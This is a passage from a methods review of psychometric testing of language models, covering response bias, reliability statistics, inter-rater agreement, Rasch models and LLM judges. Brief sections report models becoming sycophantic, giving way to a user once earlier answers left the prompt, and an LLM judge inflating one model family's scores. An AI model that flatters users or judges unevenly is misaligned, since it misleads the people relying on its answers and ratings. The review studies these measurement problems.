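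Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. The standard deviation between models is therefore √.03 = .17 of the total, so two models picked at random differ on average by about a fifth of the total standard deviation.

The other 97 per cent is variation within models, which can come from several sources:

| Source of variation within models | Effect on a comparison of two models |
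|---|---|
| Some items attract more agreement from every model | None, if both models answer the same items |
| A model answers differently on another run | Adds noise, which shrinks with repeated runs |
| Models react differently to a change of prompt | The ranking may reverse under another prompt |
| Models react differently to particular items | The ranking depends on which items the researcher chose |

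The 3 per cent figure would be the same whichever of these dominates. If the rest were all independent noise, averaging 130 scores per model would raise the share of variance between models to 80 per cent (3.9 / (3.9 + .97) = .80). If the rest came from reactions to prompts, repeating one prompt 130 times would not raise the share.

Adding models would not help in either case. The 3 per cent is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between models, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of that share more precise. Adding models from the same 49 families would improve precision even less, because of the design effect described earlier. The share would rise only if the new models differed more from one another than the first 244 did.

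Zierahn and colleagues also failed to recover the five factors. Four of the five traits correlated with each other at .92 or higher, effectively forming a single trait. Any two of these four scores therefore share about 85 per cent or more of their variance, which fails Campbell and Fiske's standard for discriminant validity. A profile that reports the four traits separately mostly repeats the same information.

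A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggests an explanation for that number. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant, shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. People generally consider it desirable to be agreeable, conscientious and calm, so if some models have had more of this training than others, several traits will rise together. Part of the shift may simply come from more consistent answers. Serapio-García and colleagues found that base models' scores on two questionnaires for the same trait were almost unrelated. A model that answers nearly at random averages close to the middle of the scale, and any training that makes its answers consistent will move its average away from the middle.

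Zierahn and colleagues conclude that language models' Big Five scores do not measure an equivalent of human personality. A conceptual paper by the same team, *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), had already argued that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. Neither paper rules out that models have other kinds of traits.

### Separating a trait from a way of answering

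*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, found that models often agree with both an item and its opposite, which people rarely do. If a model endorses both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", researchers can learn very little about its extraversion from those answers.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models this kind of answering explains. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open (with 1 to 70 billion parameters) and 10 proprietary. The models answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO and a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation, with the randomness in word choice turned off.

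They describe an answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's position on the trait, and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reverse-keyed item such as "I keep my cool". The response bias b is the respondent's tendency towards high or low numbers whatever the item says. (In the earlier formulas, b meant a model's distance from the average of all models.)

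For forward-keyed items the equation reduces to x = θ + b + ε, and for reverse-keyed items to x = 2m − θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so a respondent's forward mean F is about θ + b and the reverse mean R about 2m − θ + b. Across respondents,

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, 2m − θ + b)

= −Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) + Var(b)

= Var(b) − Var(θ)

The constant 2m doesn't affect the covariance, and the two middle terms cancel. The covariance is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both means rise together.

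The same equations give estimates for a single respondent. Suppose a model answers neuroticism items on a scale from 1 to 5, so m = 3, with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.6. Then

trait = 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3

bias = (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9

The model is slightly above the midpoint on neuroticism and strongly prefers high numbers. Using only the forward items would give a score of 4.2 and make it look anxious, while using only the reverse items and flipping the scale would give 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and make it look calm.

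Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. The table gives the correlations between forward and reverse means.

| Trait | 56 models | 95% interval for the 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | .58 to .83 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | .45 to .77 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | .69 to .88 | +.74 | −.75 |
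| Agreeableness | +.61 | .42 to .75 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | .51 to .80 | +.59 | −.82 |

The column for 51 models excludes five that each answered all 300 items with the same number. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the sample includes several sizes of the same model, but the signs are opposite on every trait.

If trait and bias are independent, and there are enough items to average out the noise, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents. For extraversion in the models, this is (1 + .81)/2, or about 90 per cent. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variance between people. These shares are less certain than the signs of r, because a correlation between trait and bias would push the shares further from 50 per cent, while the covariance formula would still hold.

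Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The size of the bias correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at between −.14 and −.25, never significantly. Proprietary models had an average bias of .23 across all the instruments that allow a comparison, against .48 for open models and .09 for the average person. The results therefore depend a good deal on which models are included, and half of the sample had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Ten proprietary models are too few to determine how much of the difference among leading assistants is bias.

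Bias was larger on the risk instruments (.51) than on the personality questionnaire (.30), which is the worst result for anyone studying caution. Some of the risk instruments are choices between lotteries labelled A and B. A model that prefers the label B will appear risk-seeking or cautious depending on whether B is the riskier lottery.

### Why a biased test looks reliable

A good Cronbach's alpha does not rule out this problem. Before computing alpha, researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a high score always means more of the trait. In the notation above, a forward item then measures θ + b and a flipped item measures θ − b. The covariance is Var(θ) + Var(b) between two items with the same key and Var(θ) − Var(b) between two items with opposite keys.

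In a hypothetical ten-item scale, the trait contributes .1 to the variance of each item, bias .4 and noise .5. If all ten items are keyed in the same direction, every pair correlates at .5 and alpha is .91. If five are reverse-keyed, the 20 pairs with the same key still correlate at .5, but the other 25 correlate at −.3. The average correlation falls to .06 and alpha to .37, although the respondents have the same traits and biases as before.

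Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments. For models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items in an instrument correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between its items, compared with −.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96, which most psychologists would read as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the alphas were around zero, and on one choice task alpha was −.52.

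These correlations could arise because models misread reverse-keyed items, especially those containing "not". When Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain negations, the correlations changed by no more than .08. They also varied how they presented the items and extracted the answers. The correlation of −.95 remained at −.83 or stronger in all ten conditions, and smaller and larger models gave nearly the same result.

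The bias is harder to explain. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so it can't be a general habit of agreeing with users, as sycophancy might produce. Each model's bias is also fairly stable within one type of instrument. Meyer and colleagues call the resulting profiles artefacts of the instrument rather than properties of the models. That goes a little too far, because a stable preference for high numbers is a property of a model, even though it isn't neuroticism.

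The two critiques support each other mainly because they find the same weakness by different methods. Multiplying 3 per cent by the 10 to 19 per cent that is not bias would leave less than 1 per cent of all variance for differences in traits, but this calculation is not valid, because the studies used different models and items, and because bias cancels out of a total score to the extent that a questionnaire balances positively and negatively keyed items.

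### Differences that an average hides

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) finds stable differences between models. Ten open models rated words instead of themselves on 14 properties, including how exciting, concrete or morally good a word's meaning is. Each model rated each of 107,083 words five times for every property that applied, which produced 74.9 million ratings.

They split each rating into an overall average and four other parts:

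rating = average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word part is the pattern all models share, such as rating "spider" as more exciting than "invoice". The model part is a model's tendency to rate every word high or low, which corresponds to the bias Meyer and colleagues describe. The model × word part is a model's consistent tendency to rate a particular word higher or lower than the other two parts predict.

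An invented example shows why this last part matters. Two models rate how exciting three words are, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| | "spider" | "invoice" | "holiday" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model H | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

G and H have the same average rating, so comparing their total scores would show no difference between them. But they rate every word differently, and if each repeats its ratings next week, those differences are stable.

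In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, the model × word interaction accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for ratings of how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. In data simulated without this interaction, its share stayed below 0.033 per cent. Consensus about words accounted for another 32.1 per cent, and the models' general tendencies and noise together made up the remaining 51 per cent.

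A model's deviations were also related across properties. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one property from either its own or another model's deviations on the other 13. The model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance. The model may have a coherent way of evaluating things, which would be close to what people mean by character. Or it may understand certain words in an unusual way and therefore deviate on every property of those words.

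This helps to reconcile individuality with the two critiques. Zierahn and colleagues' 3 per cent covers only differences in average scores, so a consistent reaction to one particular item falls in the other 97 per cent. Meyer and colleagues also average over items. Models can therefore be highly individual by Kriegmair and Wulff's measure and still score nearly the same on every trait in a questionnaire.

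To establish a trait, and not just individuality, someone would have to show that a model's deviations form a consistent pattern. If G rated all dangerous things, not only spiders, as more alarming than H did, that pattern might be called wariness. Ten models are too few to establish wariness as a dimension on which models differ, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations predict what models do in other tasks.

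### Recognising a model from its answers

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) also found stable differences using ordinary questionnaires. Nine models answered seven questionnaires, totalling 157 items, on personality, morality, dominance and sadistic impulses. Each model completed the set five times in Chinese and five times in English.

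They then trained classification programs to recognise a model from its answers. Guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11 per cent. Programs trained on four of the five rounds identified the model in the remaining round about 84 per cent of the time. Programs trained on English answers identified models from their Chinese answers up to 78 per cent of the time, and the reverse was correct up to 73 per cent of the time.

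Missing answers turned out to be informative too. Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times and recorded it as unanswered if no attempt gave a valid option. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8 per cent of items unanswered and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite only 1.9 per cent. Questions about extraversion and emotional stability produced many gaps, and questions about dominance or cruelty hardly any. The pattern of gaps alone was enough to identify a model 67 to 78 per cent of the time. (A gap can be a refusal, a statement that the item does not apply to an AI, or simply an answer in the wrong format.)

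These results are compatible with Meyer and colleagues' explanation. A program can recognise a model by its tendency to choose high numbers, so high accuracy shows only that the answers are reproducible and distinctive, not that they measure the intended traits. The success across languages makes a quirk of English wording an unlikely explanation, but a tendency to choose high numbers could easily survive translation.

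The design is well suited to claims about the nine models themselves, but much less suited to claims about how traits relate to each other. Models differed on 19 of 20 dimensions, and Kimi-K2, for example, stood out for its high dominance scores. Shao and colleagues also drew a network of correlations between the dimensions from 90 rows of data, keeping correlations of .30 or more. But the 90 rows come from only nine models, so a correlation must reach about .67 to be significant. They avoided this mistake when they compared Chinese with international developers, because they averaged each model's runs first. That left three models against six, and they treat the result as exploratory.

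### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire could have a strange factor structure and still be useful if its scores told a developer what a model will do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this for sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each and compared the scores with a task from ordinary use:

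- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and a word list measured how far the language followed gender stereotypes.
- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to people who were moving to a large American city. The requests differed only in the user's race, and the score was how much better-off the areas were that the models suggested to white users.
- For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

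The questionnaires passed the easier tests. Models gave reasonably consistent answers when Jung and colleagues rephrased the items or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt. Answers were considerably less consistent when they reversed the order of the answer options, as expected if models favour a position or a number. The correlations between questionnaires also matched theory. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores.

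However, none of the three questionnaires predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, some correlations were negative, meaning that models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more biased behaviour. A developer who picked the model with the best sexism score might have ended up with one that wrote more biased reference letters.

One possible reason is that safety training teaches models to reject openly sexist statements, while the choice of adjectives in a letter depends on patterns learned from millions of other letters. More capable models may reject such statements more reliably and also write warmer, longer letters with more stereotyped words. The scores would then be negatively correlated even if no model were secretly sexist.

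With 17 models, though, the lack of a positive correlation is weak evidence that none exists. Even if the models were independent, the 95 per cent interval around an observed correlation of zero would run from −.48 to .48, and these 17 include five Qwen and four Gemma models. A single task is also a narrow measure of sexism, so the choice of letters as the task may partly explain the result. The study shows that these scores can't be assumed to predict behaviour, but a larger sample might still find a moderate relation.

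*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for the Big Five in 11 models. Under persona prompts, the questionnaire had average alphas of .79 to .86, as good as in people, but its scores correlated with behaviour at only about .06 to .07. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the traits and the tasks, since poor reliability can't be the cause.

In its sycophancy test, models behaved consistently with their questionnaire answers when both took place in the same session, but this depended on the answers still being visible in the prompt. When the researchers separated the questionnaire from the test, several models that had rarely given way to the user did so often. A researcher who had run only the same-session version would have reported that self-reports of sycophancy predict sycophantic behaviour, when the models were largely continuing a text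 that already contained their answers.

### Profiles of anxious models

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 inventories in Russian, covering 56 traits and symptoms, from extraversion to depression. They used up to four temperature settings, with three runs at each, and chose the prompt that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. They report that nearly all the models have high neuroticism, and that personality scores are more stable across runs than anxiety and depression scores.

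The first finding conflicts with that of Shao and colleagues, who found high emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, in most of their nine models. The studies used different models, languages, questionnaires and prompts, and Fedorinina and colleagues presented a whole questionnaire at once, while Shao and colleagues asked one item at a time. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. If a change of procedure can make a typical model score as neurotic instead of calm, neither result is strong evidence about models in general.

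Fedorinina and colleagues measure stability by dividing the standard deviation of a score by its mean, which exaggerates small fluctuations when the mean is near zero, as it is on some symptom scales. The largest value for DeepSeek-R1 was 223.6 per cent. Any set of four zeros and one positive score gives this figure, whether the positive score is 1 point or 50. Fedorinina and colleagues advise caution with these values, but part of the contrast between stable personality and unstable symptoms may still come from the formula. Showing all the items in one prompt also lets a model match its later answers to its earlier ones.

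They also asked 15 people to complete the inventories and then have the chatbot they regularly use do the same, to see whether models take on their users' traits. With 15 pairs, a correlation must reach about .51 to be significant. Across 56 traits, two or three correlations would reach that level by chance even if models took on none of their users' traits.

Fedorinina and colleagues use "personality" to mean patterns in questionnaire answers, and they state that the profiles are not evidence of psychological traits in the human sense. Their design supports a description of how 22 models answer these Russian inventories under one prompt, and how much the answers vary with temperature. Calling a model "neurotic", or warning users who might be affected by an anxious assistant, would first require ruling out response bias and comparing the scores with what the models write in ordinary conversations.

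The check for bias would take little work, because Fedorinina and colleagues have released their data and one of their inventories, the BFI-2, has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Anyone could compute the mean of each set of items for each of the 22 models and correlate the two means across models. A correlation as strong as those in Meyer and colleagues' sample would be visible even with 22 models, while a clearly negative one would be the first sign that the neuroticism scores reflect the content of the items. For inventories without reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, but nobody has tested this yet. Better keying would not make items written for people suitable for language models.

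## Agreement between human raters

Researchers can compare a model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour only after raters have scored the behaviour. The more the raters disagree, the less their scores can correlate with anything else.

### How people rate a behavioural trait

Suppose researchers want to know how cautious several models are. They write a rubric that defines each score and explains how to treat borderline cases, such as an answer that partly helps and adds a warning. They sample outputs from every model, across many prompts and several runs, before anyone reads them, because picking answers that looked interesting would make the sample unrepresentative.

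At least two people score the same outputs without seeing each other's scores. They shouldn't know which model wrote each output, because a rater who has heard that model A is cautious may read caution into its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated work that participants had produced with the help of language models. The raters didn't know the model, the experimental condition or the score given by an LLM judge. Such blinding is rarely complete, because raters who regularly use a model may recognise its style.

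The researchers keep every original score, including the disagreements. If the raters discussed each difference until they agreed, and the researchers kept only the final scores, nobody could tell how much the rubric left to the raters' judgment.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand but misleading when one category is rare. In this invented example, two people each marked 200 answers as flattering or not.

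| | Second rater: flattering | Second rater: not flattering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: flattering | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First rater: not flattering | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 184 answers, or 92 per cent. But of the ten answers that the first rater called flattering, the second agreed on only two. Two people who each marked ten answers at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time (.05 × .05 + .95 × .95), simply because most answers would go unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

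κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (.92 − .905) / (1 − .905) = .16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa, used for ordered scores, gives more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 4 than to one between 2 and 3.

Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's) compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

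It also gives .16 for the table above. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with either categories or ordered scales.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things rated. Suppose the variance in caution scores is .50 from differences between answers, .20 from some raters scoring higher than others across the board, and .30 from everything else. The ICC for one rater is .50 / (.50 + .20 + .30) = .50. Averaging the scores of four raters divides the last two variances by four, so the ICC for the mean is .50 / (.50 + .125) = .80. Papers usually write these as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k), where k is the number of raters. ICC(3,1) leaves out the variance between lenient and strict raters, which raises the single-rater value here to .50 / .80 = .63. Using ICC(3,1) is reasonable if every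 rater scores every answer and only the ranking matters.

| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories such as refusal or no refusal | Cohen's kappa, reported with the full table |
| Two raters, ordered scores | Weighted kappa |
| Several raters, some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores that the researchers will average | ICC, for one rater and for the mean |

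### How many raters are enough

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters from the reliability r of one:

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving it for k gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For the average rating to reach a reliability of .80, each answer needs 4 × (1 − r) / r raters, where r is the reliability of a single rater. Contreras reports ICCs between .18 and .43 for human ratings of single answers from his 25 models. If those figures describe one rater, the trait with the lowest ICC would need 4 × .82 / .18 = 18.2 raters per answer, which rounds up to 19.

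| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the mean of four | Raters needed for .80 | Highest expected correlation with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| .18 | .47 | 19 | .42 |
| .30 | .63 | 10 | .55 |
| .43 | .75 | 6 | .66 |
| .82 | .95 | 1 | .91 |

The formula can also be used backwards to estimate the reliability of one rater when a paper reports only the coefficient for the mean. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers with an ICC(2,k) of .996. That implies about .965 for one rater, so these people did agree closely. But nine raters with a reliability of only .43 each would still produce an ICC(2,k) of .87, which a reader might mistake for close agreement between individuals.

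Researchers can rarely afford nineteen raters per answer, and they may not need that many if the claim concerns models rather than single answers. Suppose a researcher can pay for 100 ratings per model, the caution of a model's answers has a variance of 1, and each rating adds noise with a variance of 2. If five people rate each of 20 answers, the model's average has an error variance of 1/20 + 2/100 = .07. If one person rates each of 100 answers, the error variance falls to 1/100 + 2/100 = .03. The researcher still needs two or more ratings for some answers to estimate reliability. She also has to spread the raters evenly over the models, so that no model gets mostly strict ones.

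### The ceiling on correlations

Noise in ratings weakens their correlation with everything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Even if the other measure is perfect and the true correlation is 1, the expected correlation cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. The last column of the table shows this ceiling. A correlation of .40 between a questionnaire and the ratings of one person with a reliability of .18 would therefore be almost as high as possible. (A small sample can exceed the ceiling by luck.)

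The correction for attenuation estimates what a correlation would be without measurement noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire with a reliability of .90 correlates at .30 with ratings that have a reliability of .50, the corrected value is .30 / √.45 = .45. The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 25 independent models, the 95 per cent interval runs from −.11 to .62 before correction and from −.16 to .93 after it, even if both reliabilities are known exactly.

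### Fifteen models and one deteriorating user

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, used careful human ratings to study something close to a trait. They sent 15 models the same 30 daily messages from an invented user. He starts out stressed and worried about data tracking, and by the end believes that algorithms control nearly everyone and that the chatbot is his ally. One model ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering, which left 449 replies, or "model-days".

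Four trained psychology students independently rated every model-day. The main scale, called recognition stage, ran from 1 (the model treats the user's fears as questions about technology) to 4 (it consistently treats them as signs of a mental health problem). The students also rated how confident the model sounded and how much it used each of five kinds of response, such as emotional support.

| Scale | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of four |
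|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition stage | .76 | .82 | .948 |
| Education about technology | .62 | .62 | .87 |
| Recommendations | .57 | .59 | .85 |
| Psychological interpretation | .49 | .51 | .81 |
| Confidence | .36 | .33 | .66 |
| Emotional support | .35 | .37 | .70 |
| Psychoeducation | .27 | .28 | .61 |

The same four people reading the same answers were very reliable on one scale and poor on another, so a claim that raters were reliable means little unless it names the scale. Sterna and colleagues considered the last three scales too unreliable to use, yet they base one of their main contrasts on one of them, emotional support. In that contrast, GPT-5.1 comforts the user and stays, while two Claude 4.5 models refer him elsewhere. They advise caution about the result but point out that the gap exceeds one point on a three-point scale. A difference of that size is unlikely to be random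 error, but the scale's alpha of .35 leaves some doubt about what it measures.

One of the four raters consistently gave higher recognition stages than the others, with a mean of 2.47 against 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was .68 to .70 between this rater and each of the others, and .91 to .95 among the other three. Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four scores, which largely removes the effect of one extreme rater, whereas the mean would have kept a quarter of it.

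Agreement was worse on a yes/no flag for whether a model told the user to stop talking to the chatbot and see a professional. Alpha was only .17, and one rater flagged 38 per cent of the days while another flagged 6 per cent. Some raters had apparently counted any advice to seek treatment. Sterna and colleagues therefore split the flag into two, one for advice to seek professional help and one for advice to use the chatbot less or not at all. Two coders then applied the new definitions to 43 days. For the advice about the chatbot, they agreed on 95.3 per cent of the days, with a kappa of .90. Raw agreement was only slightly higher than in the invented flattery example, but kappa was far higher because the coders applied the flag to about 40 per cent of the days.

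The two coders agreed 83.7 per cent of the time on advice to seek help, with a kappa of .68. In all nine disagreements across the two flags, the second coder was stricter. The final counts follow the more generous coder, so they may be slightly too high, as readers can see from the tables Sterna and colleagues published.

The agreement of .948 covers only differences between raters. Each model had one conversation, so nobody knows whether a second conversation on the same day would have put it at the same stage. Sterna and colleagues therefore limit their results to the conversations they observed.

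### Why agreement needs differences

Four of the 15 models never left the first stage. Within these models, alpha was around zero or negative, although the raters agreed about them more than about any other models. Within Claude Sonnet 4.5, which moved from the first stage to the fourth, alpha was .84.

Kappa can be close to zero even when two raters agree on almost every score. If each rater gives a model a 1 on 29 of 30 days and a 2 on the remaining day, but they give the 2 on different days, they agree on 28 days, or 93 per cent. Chance agreement is (29/30)² + (1/30)² = 93.6 per cent, so kappa is −.03. If both had given a 1 every day, kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

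A reliability coefficient measures how well raters tell things apart, but if a model always behaves the same way, raters have no differences to detect. Two raters might agree completely about such a model because they understand the scale, or because they give everything a 1. Distinguishing these explanations requires ratings of other models, or of different behaviour by the same model. High agreement on transcripts from one model is therefore weak evidence that people can rate a trait on which models differ.

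Even the ICC of .82 for recognition stage combines differences between models with differences between days within a model. The reliability of the day on which each model first took a clinical view bears more directly on claims about models. It was .84 for one rater, based on 15 models.

The choice of sample can change an agreement coefficient a lot, even with the same raters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used an LLM judge for "evil", and two people agreed with it on 28 and 29 of 30 pairs of answers, but the pairs left out the middle of the scale, as in *Steering at the Source*. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle different languages, balanced its validation sample across low, middle and high scores, although most real scores are near the top. It calls this a more stringent test, which is true for exact agreement, because raters easily agree when nearly every answer deserves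 the top score. But a balanced sample makes it easier to get high correlations and alpha, because the answers differ more.

### Modelling how strict each rater is

If every rater scores every answer, a strict rater lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking. In larger studies, each rater usually scores only part of the material, so a language model whose answers happen to go to strict raters will look worse than it is. Rasch models estimate each rater's strictness and remove its effect from the scores.

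Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply such a model to hate speech. The objects they measure are online comments, not traits of language models, and the language models in their study are raters. Each rater answers ten questions about a comment, such as whether it is insulting or calls for violence. For two neighbouring answers on the scale, say "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

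log(probability of the higher answer / probability of the lower) = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ how much hatefulness the question demands before people say yes, α the rater's severity and τ the height of the step between the two answers. (This α has nothing to do with Krippendorff's.) Severity here means a high bar, so a severe rater gives lower scores. Sterna and colleagues use the word in the opposite sense for their rater with the high scores.

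If a comment has θ = 1 and the question has δ and τ both 0, a lenient rater (α = −.5) choosing between two neighbouring answers picks the higher one with a probability of .82, and a strict rater (α = +.5) with a probability of .62. The statistical model can recover this difference only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one person rates all of language model A's responses and another rates all of language model B's, no statistical method can tell whether a difference in scores comes from a stricter rater or a more cautious language model.

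Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 human annotators. All nine were less severe than the median person, meaning that they judged content hateful more readily. They applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than expected from their general severity, but were generally stricter about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, apparently because they took those questions more literally. Four of the models also became stricter when the questions were asked in reverse order.

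They also found that raters can agree on a scale that does not work. Each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before, but the steps were out of order for the question about violence, so its middle answers didn't mark increasing amounts of anything. Raters still agreed on that question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .76.

The same equation would suit ratings of model behaviour, with θ standing for how cautious an answer is. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend this kind of extension but did not test it.

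### Whether LLM judges can replace people

An LLM judge can rate thousands of answers for the price of a few human ratings, and some evidence supports using LLM judges in place of human raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that, in subjective domains, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. In one study it cites, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual people did.

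Some comparisons with human raters overstate how well an LLM judge performs. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge correlated more strongly with the mean of 16 experts' scores than the experts did with one another. But the mean of 16 experts' scores contains much less noise than one expert's scores. If any two experts correlate at .40, a seventeenth expert who is no better than the rest will correlate at about .60 with the mean of the other 16. A fair test compares the judge's correlation with the experts' mean to each expert's correlation with the mean of the other experts.

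Other papers validate judges against each other. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports correlations of .78 to .90 between its judges and cites them as support for its method, but judges that share a bias would produce the same correlations.

In *M-GATE*, the three LLM judges correlated at about .83 with one another, while the three human raters agreed less well, with an alpha of .69. If judges and people measured the same quality with independent errors, a judge's ratings and a person's should correlate at roughly √(.83 × .69) = .76. The actual correlation was about .65. The gap suggests that the judges share something that people don't, or the reverse, though alpha is only a stand-in for the correlation between people.

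Researchers can observe judges' shared errors directly on tasks with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. All three papers apply the design-effect formula to the judges' errors.

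| Judges | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | .39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | .21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | .56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | .36 | 2.6 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Choosing judges from different developers helped little in his data, where the average correlation was .44 within families and .39 across them. *SynthAVE* finds a larger difference, .53 within families and .34 across. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models shared more errors than weak ones, even though they made fewer. Pairing a strong model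 with a weak one gave an average correlation of only .07, so a mixed panel contained more independent evidence, but it was not always more accurate. Its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time on one benchmark, against 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, and 71.3 per cent of the time on another, against 68.0 per cent for those three.

Human raters share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on his tasks, but he simulated those people by drawing from the pooled labels, so the estimate doesn't account for individual raters' habits.

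None of these tasks involved traits, for which no answer key exists, and the evidence on traits is thinner and more mixed:

- *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used three LLM judges to rate the creativity of 35 models. Their mean had an ICC of .48 to .67, which implies only .24 to .40 for one judge. One of the paper's authors, rating 60 items blind, agreed with the majority of the judges 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when they were unanimous.
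- In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people had trouble rating the bias of single answers consistently, but their scores rose with the judge's overall. They used less of the scale than the judge did, perhaps because they read summaries instead of full answers.
- *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), which rates traits of users instead of models, finds that people and LLMs agree more on the order of scores than on the scores themselves, and that only some traits are reliable.

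An LLM judge that ranks outputs in the same order as human raters is good enough for many purposes, provided it treats all models alike. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the LLM judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 and work produced with Claude models 3.56, while human raters gave 3.52 and 3.40. The judge scored both families higher than the humans did, but it raised GPT's scores more, so the gap between the families grew from .12 to .29. A high correlation between judge and human ratings across all the outputs could easily hide a bias like this, which directly affects comparisons between models.

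*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that an LLM judge agrees with itself 86 per cent of the time, while different judges agree with each other 76 per cent of the time. Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts reduces its inconsistency with itself but doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of judge. It is safer to have the judge rate everything and have people rate a random subset from every model without seeing the judge's scores. Researchers can then check whether the judge rates each model too high or too low. If it favours some models, they can correct for this or use the human scores instead.

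### Agreement on the wrong construct

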